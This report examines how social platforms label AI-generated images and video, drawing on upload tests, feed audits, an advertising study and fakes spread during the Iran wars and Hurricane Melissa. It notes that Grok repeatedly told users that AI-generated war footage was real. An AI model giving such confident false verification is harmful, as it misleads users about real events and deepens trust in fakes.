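Asking people to declare AI use is least useful when they want viewers to believe a fake. Rijsbosch and colleagues found 43 deepfakes through general keyword searches, and only one had a caption that mentioned AI, though some of the uploaders may not have meant to deceive anyone.

Even if a creator discloses AI use, the label can be lost when other users copy the clip to another platform. Stanusch and colleagues traced one such clip to a YouTube channel that specialised in AI-generated explosions. The channel published what looked like a nuclear blast and disclosed that it was synthetic. Other users then copied the clip to platforms including TikTok, where it appeared without a label as real footage from Iran.

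On Instagram, the same researchers found a video of invented interviews with people in Iran after the supposed fall of the government. The description called it satire and included the hashtag #ai, so the uploader could claim to have disclosed the use of AI. But users had to expand the text to see this, and most people scrolling past would have seen only the opening, "EXCLUSIVE: Interviewing Iranians". Meta required an AI label on the video, but it had none.

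### Commercial advertising

The main count of commercial ads, by Resemble AI, found almost no disclosure of AI use. Rijo (2026) described the study in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*. Resemble AI sells software for detecting synthetic media. Advertisers should be easier to supervise than ordinary users, because they pay the platform, which reviews their ads before showing them and can ask about AI use then.

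In September 2026, Resemble searched Meta's public ad archive for the names of 509 companies and ran 37,768 image and video files from Facebook and Instagram ads through its own detector. The detector flagged 3,379 files, or about 9%, as AI-generated or manipulated. Only two of those files came from ads whose text mentioned AI. Of the fakes it labelled, Resemble classed 70% as photorealistic, and 46% showed a person.

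Resemble has a commercial interest in finding large amounts of undeclared AI media, and the final page of its report advertises its detection models. The 9% figure depends heavily on how often the detector is wrong. If it wrongly flagged 1% of authentic files, about 350 of the 3,379 flagged files would be authentic. The finding that disclosure was rare depends less on the detector's accuracy, because even if half of the flags were false, there would be only two disclosures among nearly 1,700 AI files.

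Resemble sorted the files into three groups, which came from the brands' own pages, from other advertisers such as retailers and affiliates, and from clickbait or scam pages that used a brand's name as a lure. The total of 3,379 includes all three groups, so it can't serve as a count of undisclosed AI use by well-known brands.

Resemble looked for disclosure in the ad's text, so an ad with one of Meta's AI labels but no mention of AI in its copy would count as undisclosed. The count shows that advertisers rarely disclose AI use in their ad copy, but not how often Meta labels their ads. Resemble also found no provenance metadata in any of the 971 files it checked. Advertisers didn't necessarily remove it, because Rijsbosch and colleagues found that platforms often strip such markers from uploaded posts.

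Not every one of the 3,379 files broke a rule. Some showed stylised graphics that nobody would mistake for a photograph. New York has required disclosure of synthetic performers in ads since June 2026, and the EU's disclosure rules for deepfakes took effect in August. Rijo explained that both place most of the duty on whoever makes or uses the ad, not on the platform. Resemble couldn't determine where most of the ads had run, so it is unclear how many fell under either law. A more reliable test would use human coders with no stake in selling detection, record Meta's labels as well as the ad text, and include only ads known to have run in places with a disclosure duty.

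Some commercial promotion never goes through ad review. Stanusch and colleagues found mass-production accounts on TikTok that used ordinary posts to promote questionable health supplements and AI tools. For these posts, TikTok depended on creator labels, which most of the accounts used inconsistently or not at all.

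## Labels triggered by markers inside AI-generated files

Provenance markers let a platform label AI-generated media without relying on what uploaders declare. Gao and colleagues found nine platforms that describe this method: Behance, DeviantArt, Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. Journalists and researchers ran four upload tests of automatic labelling between October 2025 and September 2026. In each test, the platforms left at least a third of the posts unlabelled.

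### One file's path from the generator to the feed

Suppose someone makes a photorealistic picture of a flooded street with ChatGPT and posts it on Instagram. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, puts two markers in the image. The first is a set of Content Credentials, which name OpenAI as the issuer and list AI generation among the steps that produced the file. A signature ties the credentials to that file, so software can detect later changes to either. According to TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, a valid signature doesn't prove that the signer's statements are accurate or that the signer is trustworthy. The second is the SynthID watermark, which is part of the picture itself.

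Some generators write no machine-readable marker. Rijsbosch and colleagues found only a visible watermark in the two files they made with the AI tool Luma. In October 2025, the developer version of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, also left out Content Credentials, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Rijsbosch and colleagues found Content Credentials in a Sora video from OpenAI's developer site in September 2026, so OpenAI seems to have added them since.

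The user then saves the picture and uploads it. Ordinary editing and copying can destroy metadata, and people can also remove it on purpose. A watermark is more durable, but it can fail too. Indicator reported in July 2026 that Reuters had altered 40 images from Meta AI and that Meta's detector missed 22 of them. According to the EBU, an association of public broadcasters, Meta replied that the detector was a preview and that its watermark should survive common edits but could be lost after heavier ones.

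A platform can miss a marker in an uploaded file if its software checks one metadata field and ignores another. Content Credentials take more work to check, because the software has to validate the signature, decide whether to trust the signer and find the statement about AI. The checker described in OpenAI's *Content provenance*, for example, reports a match for Content Credentials only if the record is valid, names OpenAI as the issuer and includes an AI-generation step. SynthID watermarks need a separate detector.

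Platforms usually convert uploads into their own formats, which often removes the metadata. A platform can still label the file if it reads the marker before converting it. But without the metadata, viewers can't inspect the file's history, and if someone saves a copy and posts it elsewhere, the next platform has less information for deciding whether to label it.

Finally, the platform decides whether to tell viewers what it found. Andy Parsons, who leads Adobe's work on content authenticity, told Indicator that many platforms read Content Credentials but sometimes use them only internally. Platforms have some reason for caution, since an authentic photo retouched with an AI tool can also carry an AI marker.

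Losses at each step multiply. The share of AI-generated files that get a label because of a marker is

coverage from markers = *g* × *s* × *r* × *d*

where *g* is the share of files that the generator marks, *s* is the share of those whose marker survives until upload, *r* is the share of surviving markers that the platform recognises, and *d* is the share of recognised markers that lead to a label. If each step works 90% of the time, only about 66% of the files get a label. Upload tests keep *g* and *s* close to 100%, so their results mostly reflect *r* and *d*. Marker-based coverage of ordinary posts should be lower.

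### The first two tests, in October 2025

In the smallest test, The Washington Post made one video with Sora, confirmed that the file carried Content Credentials, and posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and viewers had to click on the description to find the words "Altered or synthetic content", which did not mention AI. All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials from the clip, and none let users see them.

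One video can't show how often a platform labels AI media. But all eight platforms discarded the credentials, which suggests common practice rather than a fault affecting one upload.

The seven platforms that showed nothing had not all made the same promise. TikTok and LinkedIn clearly fell short, because they had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI-generated video. According to The Washington Post, Meta and Pinterest had promised to use the standard only for images, although Meta had extended its general labelling plan to video in April 2024. X had left the coalition behind the standard after Elon Musk bought the company, and Snapchat appeared to have no connection with it.

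Google told the newspaper that Content Credentials were one part of its strategy and that adoption would take time. LinkedIn and Pinterest declined to comment on the record, and Meta, OpenAI, Snapchat, TikTok and X did not respond.

Indicator published its first test the same month, and it was much larger. The five platforms correctly labelled 169 of the test's 516 posts, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own in-app AI tool but none of the other AI videos. Google and Meta regularly failed to label media made with their own generators.

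Those failures are the hardest to excuse because Google and Meta controlled both the tool that made the file and the platform that received it, whereas a platform may struggle to read a marker that a competitor designed.

Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings. They declined to comment on the record but told Indicator that labelling was a work in progress and would improve. Google, LinkedIn and OpenAI did not respond. Claire Leibowicz of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works with technology companies, urged companies to identify any specific technical obstacles so that others could help solve them.

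### March 2026 and the mismatch between standards

In Indicator's second test, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of the AI media, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved since October, and that Google had begun to add Content Credentials more consistently.

The standards body IPTC used these results to work out which markers each platform reads. OpenAI and Google both record in Content Credentials that AI made the file, but use different versions of the standard. Meta AI writes the same information, in the same vocabulary, into an ordinary metadata field that IPTC maintains. A platform can therefore identify every image from one company and miss every image from another.

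| Platform | Meta AI files (IPTC field) | OpenAI files (Content Credentials) | Google files (Content Credentials, different version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Labels some | Apparently doesn't read them | Apparently doesn't read them |
| LinkedIn | Misses them | Labels all | Labels all |
| Pinterest | Labels them | Labels all | Misses them |

LinkedIn and Pinterest both scored 67%, but for different reasons. Each recognised files from two of the three generators, which would be expected to give that score if each generator had supplied a third of the files. The percentages therefore depend partly on which generators' files a platform can read.

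Instagram's result looks even worse by the same reasoning, because a platform that reads only the IPTC field could label at most the Meta AI images. If those were a third of the 105, Instagram labelled fewer than half of the images from its parent company's own tool. The upload device may explain some of these misses, but most users would not know that their choice of device mattered.

IPTC recommends that every generator write both kinds of metadata. It has an interest in wider use of its own field, but its advice is easy to follow, and if Meta had done so, LinkedIn could have read a marker in Meta's images. Indicator found no Content Credentials in media from Meta AI's website, even though Meta sits on the steering committee of the coalition that promotes them. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues still found only the ordinary metadata field in their Meta AI image.

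Writing both markers would not help when a platform overlooks a marker it can already read, as Instagram did with some Meta AI images. Platforms also need to keep up as the standards change. Pinterest read Content Credentials but missed Google's version of them.

### The Maastricht test of September 2026

Rijsbosch and colleagues tested more generators with far fewer files. On 21 September 2026, they posted 17 files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok and X, and also posted the eight that were videos to YouTube. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. The table compares their results with Indicator's second test.

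| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not in the test |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not in the test |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not in the test | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

All four platforms labelled the files from their own company's AI tools: Meta AI on Instagram, CapCut on TikTok, Grok on X and Gemini on YouTube. This is a clear improvement on October 2025, when Google and Meta regularly failed to label files from their own tools, but the new result is based on one or two files per platform.

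The platforms still missed many files from other companies. X did not label the Meta AI image or either CapCut file, and YouTube missed the Grok video. TikTok, which says it reads Content Credentials, did not label either OpenAI file, although both contained them. It labelled Adobe's video but not Adobe's image. Both contained Content Credentials, so TikTok can't have missed the image simply because it doesn't recognise Adobe's marker.

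YouTube's handling of OpenAI videos suggests that one good result may not last. It disclosed The Washington Post's Sora clip as AI-generated in October 2025 and labelled every OpenAI file in March 2026, but it missed the Sora video in September. One missed file doesn't establish a decline, and the videos came from different versions of OpenAI's service. But the miss supports the advice Claire Wardle, a communications researcher at Cornell University, gave Indicator after the first test, that researchers and regulators need regular audits and can't assume a labelling system works because a company has launched it.

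The researchers found no machine-readable marker in the Luma video, but YouTube still labelled it, perhaps using its newer system for detecting unmarked files. The 61% figure therefore covers all automatic labelling, and the share of markers that platforms recognised may be somewhat lower.

### Has Instagram improved?

Instagram labelled 14% of the files in one test and 82% in another six months later, but the two tests are not directly comparable. In the first, Indicator posted 105 images made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the second, Rijsbosch and colleagues posted nine images and eight videos made with ten tools, all from essentially the same prompt. Only five of those 17 files came from Google, Meta or OpenAI, so most of the later score depends on tools that Indicator never tried. The later score also appears to include labels that viewers could find only in the post's description.

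The small sample matters less than these differences. The 95% confidence interval for 14 of 17 is about 59% to 94%, well above the interval of about 9% to 22% for 15 of 105. But files from the same tool usually carry the same marker, so a platform tends to recognise all of them or none. The 17 files from ten tools therefore provide less independent information than 17 unrelated files would, and the 105 images from three tools provide much less than 105 unrelated images would.

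A fairer comparison uses only the three companies that appear in both tests. In September, Instagram labelled all five of their files: one from Meta AI, two from Gemini and two from OpenAI. According to IPTC, Instagram could not read the markers in Google's and OpenAI's files in March. Five files are very few, but they suggest that Instagram now labels media from companies whose markers it previously could not read.

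Meta may not be responsible for all of the improvement. OpenAI changed how it marks images in May 2026, between the two tests, which could have made its files easier to recognise. But Instagram also labelled the Grok and Runway files, so OpenAI's change alone can't explain the result. If changes to generators' markers caused the improvement, it would not extend to tools whose markers have stayed the same.

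The evidence for the other platforms is weaker. YouTube's interval of about 31% to 86% includes its earlier score of roughly half. TikTok's interval of about 36% to 78% starts just above the third it labelled in March, but the change in tools could explain that difference. Indicator's two tests are a better guide to the trend because they used similar methods, and four of the five platforms improved from the first to the second.

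### What remains in the file after upload

Before deleting their posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded what they could and checked the files again. The ordinary interface let them download Reels from Instagram, images from X and everything from TikTok. They retrieved the YouTube videos through the creator's account.

Most of the original markers were gone. The only ones left were signals that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect, which is consistent with watermarks being more durable than metadata. Removing metadata was still normal almost a year after The Washington Post found that all eight platforms discarded Content Credentials.

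Suppose X correctly labels an AI image, and a user saves the image and posts it on LinkedIn. X's label is part of the website, not the image file, so the saved copy does not include it. If X has also removed the Content Credentials, LinkedIn cannot read them and may show the image without a label. Each repost from one platform to another creates the same risk, and viral fakes often spread this way.

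TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI labels into downloaded files, both as ordinary metadata and as Content Credentials. YouTube included Content Credentials in some downloads. The European Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that labels stay with media when users reshare it, and TikTok's practice shows that a large platform can do this for downloads too.

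TikTok's record is uneven, though. C2PA (2026), the coalition that runs the standard, praised TikTok's "early and scaled implementation" of Content Credentials when the company joined its steering committee in July. Two months later, TikTok missed both OpenAI files. In the same announcement, the coalition credited TikTok with labelling over 3 billion pieces of AI content, but this total combines Content Credentials and watermarks with labels that creators added, so it doesn't show how many marked files TikTok recognised or missed.

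### Whether a second marker helps

OpenAI has responded to the loss of metadata by adding a watermark. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 19 May, announced that the company would put SynthID in images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. OpenAI kept Content Credentials, which can hold more detail, and said the watermark would preserve a signal when the metadata did not survive. At the same time, it joined C2PA's conformance programme, which is meant to make its credentials easier for platforms to read and pass on. It extended SynthID to audio at the end of July.

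The Maastricht test partly supports this reasoning. Rijsbosch and colleagues found SynthID in their ChatGPT image, as OpenAI had promised, and watermarks generally survived uploading. They did not find SynthID in the Sora video, which OpenAI's announcement had not covered. A Sora video that loses its Content Credentials may therefore have no marker that a platform outside OpenAI can check.

A second marker helps only if the platform checks for it. TikTok did not label the ChatGPT image, even though it had both Content Credentials and SynthID. None of the four platforms names SynthID among the signals it uses, though Meta's phrase "industry-standard AI signals" could cover SynthID.

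Until recently, outside platforms had little opportunity to check for these watermarks. When The Washington Post ran its test, the public could not use either Google's SynthID detector or OpenAI's detector for Sora. Indicator reported that Google announced a detection service in May 2026 for businesses that use its cloud platform. OpenAI opened its checker to developers in July. OpenAI's service recognises only media from OpenAI and does not yet check video, while TikTok's public detector covers only tools from its parent company ByteDance, according to the EBU. A platform that wanted to find every watermark would have to run several detectors on each upload.

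Some of those detectors don't exist yet, and others are unreliable. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined 13 companies that make AI generators. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from its own tool. A detector's failure to find a watermark is also poor evidence that a picture is authentic. OpenAI warns that its checker can miss files that have damaged signals or come from older models.

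### Technical difficulty or low priority

Companies describe marker-based labelling as technically unfinished. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, 2026), Meta's head of public policy for Europe wrote that the company was working with others on durable and technically feasible ways to identify AI media. He also warned that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people. He did not say why Instagram had missed so many marked files in March.

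Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms have the talent to implement Content Credentials immediately and lack only the will. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI transparency law, concluded from the same test that consistent labelling requires platforms to coordinate, which they seem unwilling or unable to do, and that nobody can take their voluntary commitments seriously.

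Technical problems plausibly explain some of the failures to label AI-generated files. Generators use different versions of the same standard, watermarks need separate detectors, and markers disappear before a file reaches the platform. No platform can fix these problems alone. A company might therefore label files from one generator reliably and miss many from another, even if it has tried to keep its promise.

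They don't explain the most basic failures. LinkedIn recognised both Google's and OpenAI's credentials in March, when Instagram recognised neither, so reading both was already possible. In October 2025, Google and Meta missed media from their own tools, which they could have recognised without a competitor's agreement. By September 2026, every platform in the Maastricht test labelled files from its own tools, and Instagram also labelled files from several competitors' tools. The speed of that change suggests that at least some of the earlier failures happened because the platforms gave labelling a low priority.

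Laws that took effect in August 2026 put more pressure on the companies that make generators. California's law applies immediately to providers with at least a million users, while the EU's gives providers whose generators were already on the market until 2 December to make their output detectable. If providers comply, fewer files will reach platforms without a marker. But this will not lead to more labels on platforms that ignore markers, as TikTok did with both OpenAI files.

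## Unlabelled fakes in ordinary feeds and during crises

If a file has no readable marker and its uploader has not declared AI use, the platform has to rely on detection software, matching against known fakes, user reports or fact-checkers. All four are less certain than reading a marker, and most work only once a fake has begun to spread.

### Finding a fake without a marker

A *classifier* is software trained on many AI-generated and authentic files to tell the two apart. It scores a new video by how closely it resembles the AI-generated examples. A high score is weaker evidence than a marker, which comes from the tool that made the file and so directly indicates its origin. Compression and editing can destroy the faint traces that a classifier relies on, and a new AI tool may leave different ones. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that there is no guidance yet on how platforms should handle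 classifiers' false labels.

Matching starts from a fake that someone has already identified. The platform turns the clip into a compact digital fingerprint and looks for uploads with a similar one. This works well for unaltered copies, but cropping, mirroring or added text can change the fingerprint enough that the platform misses the copy. If the platform accepts looser matches, it also catches news reports that show the clip to debunk it. Matching can also miss a new AI video of the same scene, because it is not a copy. The Oversight Board's *Deceptive AI on Social Media During Conflicts is a Growing Threat* describes a video that users quickly reshared on Facebook, Instagram and X, even though it was very similar to one that fact-checkers at the news agency AFP had rated fake.

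User reports depend on viewers noticing that something is wrong, because people who believe a video is real have no reason to report it as AI-generated. In October 2025, a Sora video on TikTok showed a woman apparently telling a television reporter about selling food stamps for cash. The New York Times analysed comments from more than 3,000 users and found that nearly two-thirds responded as if the video were real, according to *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready* (2025), The Star's reprint of the newspaper's article. The newspaper used AI tools to help sort the comments, so the exact share is uncertain.

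Fact-checkers can look for the original source, compare the location with other footage and contact people who were there. Their verdict on a single clip is usually more reliable than a classifier's score, but they can examine only a few clips a day. X relies instead on volunteers, through Community Notes, and Meta has increasingly adopted the same approach on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Citizen Digital's *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* cites a 2025 study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas in which more than 90% of notes proposed on X were never published. Some of those notes probably deserved rejection, but a fake can keep spreading while its note waits for approval. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* adds that volunteers may trust unreliable detection tools too readily.

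### YouTube's internal detector

YouTube announced its own detection system on 27 May 2026, MacRumors' *YouTube Will Now Automatically Label AI Videos Even When Creators Don't* (2026) reported. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* (2026) describes the system only as "new internal signals". If a creator has not said whether a video uses AI and the system detects significant photorealistic AI use, YouTube adds a label. YouTube notifies the creator, who can remove the label by answering "No" to the question about AI use.

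Labels are permanent on videos made with YouTube's own tools and on videos labelled after manual review, but YouTube's rules on Content Credentials are less clear. According to the announcement, the label is permanent if the credentials indicate that the content is fully AI-generated, while according to YouTube's help page, it is permanent on any content that contains them. The difference matters to creators who film a real scene and use AI for a small edit.

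YouTube therefore treats its detector as less reliable than markers, and creators can correct its mistakes quickly. But a creator who wants to deceive viewers can also remove the label by answering "No", unless YouTube reviews the video manually. The announcement describes automatic labels only for creators who have not answered, so it is unclear what happens when a creator has already answered "No" at upload.

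Neither the announcement nor the help page gives an error rate. Outside evidence is limited to two findings by Rijsbosch and colleagues. YouTube labelled the unmarked Luma video in their upload test, and AI labels were much more common on YouTube videos uploaded from July 2026 onwards than on earlier ones. The detector's introduction may explain the increase, but creators may also have uploaded or declared more AI videos in those months.

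### The Maastricht feed sample

The Maastricht audit is the best available check on how often platforms label deepfakes that people see in ordinary use. At the end of August 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used new accounts to collect 150 posts for each of 20 keywords on Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Fifteen of the keywords were general terms, such as "storm" and "disaster", related to risks that the DSA asks platforms to reduce. After removing duplicates, posts with several images or videos, and anything uploaded before 25 August 2023, they had 10,722 posts left.

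They then drew a random sample of 500, with 100 posts from the general keywords and 25 from the AI keywords on each platform. Three of the researchers coded the posts. All three judged the first 50, two judged each of the rest, and they settled disagreements by discussion. To decide whether an AI-generated post was a deepfake, they imagined someone with little digital experience watching it once at normal speed, so their count probably includes some fakes that an experienced viewer would recognise.

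The coders found 75 deepfakes, of which 32 came from the 100 posts under AI keywords and 43 from the 400 posts under general keywords. Of those 43, 14 carried an AI label, or 33%. The 95% interval for a proportion *p* in a sample of *n*, by Wilson's method, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 14/43 and *n* = 43, this gives 34% plus or minus 13.5 percentage points, or roughly 20% to 47%. Even the upper end is below half. The 29 unlabelled deepfakes made up about 7% of the posts from the general keywords, so someone scrolling through those results would have met one in roughly every 14 posts.

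The count of labelled deepfakes appears to include labels applied by creators, although the audit's abstract calls the labels "platform-applied". Creators applied about 40% of the AI labels in the full Instagram and TikTok collections. If the same share held for the 14 labelled deepfakes, the platforms would have identified only about eight of the 43 themselves, or around 20%. This estimate is rough because people who post deepfakes about war or politics may declare AI use less often than others.

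Coverage was generally much higher for posts that the researchers found with AI keywords. Creators who mention AI use in a caption are more willing to declare it and may also be less likely to strip out markers. The caption itself may also help the platform detect AI use. The full collection shows a similar contrast, although its figures are shares of all posts, not just AI-generated ones.

| Platform | Posts with an AI label, AI keywords | Posts with an AI label, general keywords |
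|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 74% | 19% |
| TikTok | 50% | 11% |
| X | 18% | 1% |
| YouTube | 33% | 5% |

X's 1% could mean that X labels very little AI-generated media or that its search results contained little of it. In the smaller sample, each platform had labelled between 20% and 50% of the AI-generated posts found with general keywords, which suggests that X's figure is low at least partly because few of its search results were AI-generated.

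Visible marks in images and videos added little to the disclosure in labels and captions. Of 141 posts made with AI or other 3D-rendering tools, 31 had a watermark or a written mention of AI in the image or video. In 14 of the 31, the only mark was a small Gemini logo in the corner. Twenty-five of the 31 also had an AI label or a mention of AI in the caption.

### Views, deletions and missed fakes

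The 59 deepfakes with view counts had a median of 160,000 views and a mean of 8 million, because a few posts had enormous audiences. Both figures include labelled and unlabelled deepfakes. The platforms' recommendations favour popular posts, so the typical deepfake on these services probably reaches far fewer people.

When the researchers checked again two to four weeks later, only four of the 75 deepfakes were gone, three from TikTok and one from Instagram. Two of the four had labels. The researchers could not tell whether the platforms or the uploaders had deleted them. Another four, all on X, showed sexual content and were age-restricted. Platforms may have removed other deepfakes before the collection began, but deepfakes that reached the recommendations usually stayed online. The 75 included invented war footage and short AI-generated segments inside longer compilations.

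The five labelled posts that the coders had not judged to be AI-generated could also change the result. If all five were deepfakes from the general keywords, coverage would rise from 33% to 40% (19 of 48). Fakes that both the coders and the platforms missed would lower coverage.

Rijsbosch and colleagues warn against treating percentages from such a small sample as platform-wide rates, and note that platforms often change their rules and detection methods. The preprint covers only Instagram Reels and YouTube Shorts, so it leaves out Instagram's still images. It also leaves out fakes in which only the sound is artificial. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* describes one from the 2026 war with Iran, when the official account of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted genuine pictures of him with an AI-generated voice, and he appeared to address Iranians in Farsi.

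### Fabricated footage of the fighting with Iran

Reports from crises can show what happened to particular fakes, but not what share of all fakes the platforms labelled. Journalists look for clips that are spreading widely and deceiving people, so they are more likely to write about a platform's failures than about a fake it labelled within minutes.

Israel began strikes on Iran on 13 June 2025. Within about a week, the three most viewed fake videos BBC Verify found had a combined total of over 100 million views across several platforms, according to the BBC's *Israel-Iran conflict unleashes wave of AI disinformation*. One AI-generated image of missiles falling on Tel Aviv had 27 million views. The BBC did not record which of the fakes carried labels.

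After the BBC contacted TikTok, the company removed a video with 21.1 million views that appeared to show Iranian air defences shooting down an Israeli fighter jet. The footage came from a flight-simulator game, so software that looks only for AI would have correctly ignored it, and viewers would still have been deceived. Matching images against earlier posts might have helped with some other fakes. EDMO's *The first AI war* traced a picture of a bomb crater, shared on Instagram and YouTube as evidence of an Iranian strike, to an art account that had posted it before the war.

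Many more AI fakes appeared during the next war, which began when the United States and Israel launched strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online* (Thompson, 2026) reported that The New York Times had identified over 110 different AI-generated images and videos about the war within two weeks. In an article republished by MyJoyOnline, BBC Verify estimated that AI fakes had collected hundreds of millions of views. One fake video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts. A platform that had confirmed one copy as fake could have searched for the others, and near-identical copies should have been the easiest to find.

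X knew about a fake video of the Burj Khalifa, a skyscraper in Dubai, in flames, so its handling of the video is harder to explain as a failure of detection. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, asked a paying account that had posted the video to label it as AI, according to *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, an AFP report published by Arab News (2026). The account ignored him, and the post stayed online and gained more than 2 million views. X could have added its own "Made with AI" label without any detection software, but AFP did not mention X doing so.

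The request came during X's campaign against undeclared AI war videos. Joe Bodnar of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, told AFP that the feeds he monitored were still full of AI-generated media about the war. He pointed to an AI clip of an Iranian strike on Israel that had more views than Bier's announcement of the policy. X did not respond when AFP asked how many accounts it had stopped paying. Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech called the policy reasonable but doubted that X could catch most fakes without penalising some authentic footage.

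X's chatbot, Grok, also gave wrong answers to users who asked whether videos were real. In many cases that BBC Verify saw, it insisted that AI-generated footage was authentic. The BBC had found the same problem in June 2025, when Grok repeatedly said that an AI video of trucks carrying missiles out of a mountain was real. A user who saw no label and then asked Grok could become more confident that a fake video was real.

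Some fakes carried readable markers. The Tehran Times, a state-linked Iranian newspaper, shared a fake satellite image on X of damage to an American naval base in Bahrain. BBC Verify ran it through Google's SynthID detector, which indicated that a Google AI tool had generated or edited it. Platforms other than Google's had little access to that detector at the time. Much less is known about how Meta and TikTok responded to the war. Neither company answered when the BBC asked whether it planned a measure like X's, and neither responded to CNN about the spread of war fakes, according to ABC17 News.

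### Sora clips of arrests and protests in the United States

In late 2025, many of the fakes about American immigration enforcement came from OpenAI's video app Sora, which added a visible logo and invisible metadata. Platforms therefore had more evidence that these videos were AI-generated than they had for many war fakes. Yet The New York Times found dozens of Sora videos on YouTube without the label that YouTube was already applying automatically to such clips. It also reported that labels sometimes appeared only after thousands or even millions of people had watched.

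One Facebook account posted a series of videos of invented raids by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). 404 Media's *AI-Generated Sora Videos of ICE Raids Are Wildly Viral on Facebook* described one clip, of officers leading away Walmart employees, that had 4 million views even though a patch on one officer's vest read "POICE". Euronews reported in March 2026 that the account's viral videos had disappeared from Facebook. It is unclear whether Meta or the account removed them.

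Another series showed New York police officers arresting ICE agents. *Videos Of NYPD Officers Arresting ICE Agents Are NOT Real* (Duke, 2025), published by the fact-checking site Lead Stories, traced many of the clips to one creator on TikTok and Instagram. Many of the originals displayed Sora's logo, but other users copied the videos and spread them on more platforms. Euronews found no watermark on most of the videos in a separate group of ICE fakes. The detection company TruthScan still suspected that they came from Sora, because each clip lasted exactly 10 or 15 seconds, the lengths that Sora 2 offered. A platform could use clip length as one clue among several, but plenty of authentic clips are also that long.

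Some fakes kept the logo of the AI tool that made them. The German broadcaster DW found the Sora logo plainly visible in a TikTok video of an ICE officer entering a university classroom. A logo is a poor substitute for a platform label, because users can crop it out and viewers may not know what it means.

TikTok also missed a political fake. The video showed the White House, with a voice that sounded like President Trump's berating his cabinet over the release of documents about Jeffrey Epstein. Within days, more than 3 million people had viewed it without an AI label, according to NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation. When The New York Times asked about the wave of fakes, Meta said it could not always label every AI-generated video. TikTok and X did not respond.

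### Hurricane Melissa

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025, about a month after the launch of Sora 2. Forecasters had warned of it for days, which gave creators time to prepare fakes and platforms just as much time to prepare to look for them. Chan and Sobhan (2025) reported in *Phony AI videos of Hurricane Melissa flood social media* that fakes, such as one of sharks in a hotel pool, drew millions of views on X, TikTok and Instagram.

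As Hurricane Melissa neared Jamaica, AFP found AI clips of the storm on TikTok, only some of which were labelled, although TikTok required disclosure of realistic AI media, according to The Standard's *AI generated fakes proliferate as Hurricane Melissa nears Jamaica*. After AFP flagged the videos, TikTok appeared to remove more than two dozen, along with several accounts that specialised in them. TikTok could evidently act once the videos were flagged, so it failed mainly in finding or prioritising them. AFP also found a few examples on Facebook and Instagram.

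Eurovision News Spotlight's *Deluge of AI-generated and old content masks true impact of Hurricane Melissa* describes a clip with almost half a million views and no AI label. Journalists found Google's SynthID watermark in it, which would have been enough to identify it as AI-generated. Another clip, apparently showing a man being swept away by floodwater, had a Sora logo and an AI hashtag, yet many commenters asked whether anyone had helped him.

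On X, corrections came from users through Community Notes. A fake picture of a wrecked Jamaican hospital collected tens of thousands of shares and likes before a note eventually identified it as AI-generated, the Miami Herald reported. The New Zealand Herald meanwhile used the picture in a news story, then later corrected the story by removing it. One copy of the shark video also received a note.

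Some clips reached Facebook without the AI labels their creators had added elsewhere. An Australian account shared an aerial view of a storm on Facebook as footage of Hurricane Melissa. AAP's *AI videos, old storm footage mislabelled as 'Hurricane Melissa' online* traced it to a TikTok account that had labelled it as AI. Full Fact's *Video appearing to show Hurricane Melissa from above is AI* traced a similar clip to an account with many other AI-generated storm videos. The creators may not have intended to deceive anyone, since the false claim came from people who reposted the videos with new captions.

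Disaster footage spreads so quickly that a correct label can arrive too late. During the Texas floods of July 2025, a TikTok compilation that opened with an AI-generated clip of girls struggling in a torrent had over 350,000 views a day after posting, according to Eurovision News Spotlight's *TikTok disaster accounts use Texas flood fakes to boost engagement*. The Maastricht upload test checked for labels after 24 hours, so it would have counted a label added to such a video just before then as a success. The feed sample recorded whether a label was present at the end of August, but not when the platform had added it. To measure the delay, researchers would need to check new posts every few hours and record the view count when each label first appears.

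## Authentic photos and videos labelled as AI

Platforms have put AI labels on real photographs. The best-documented cases come from 2024, when Meta began labelling posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads based on markers in their files. Photographers soon found "Made with AI" labels on pictures they had taken with a camera.

### How retouching triggered the label

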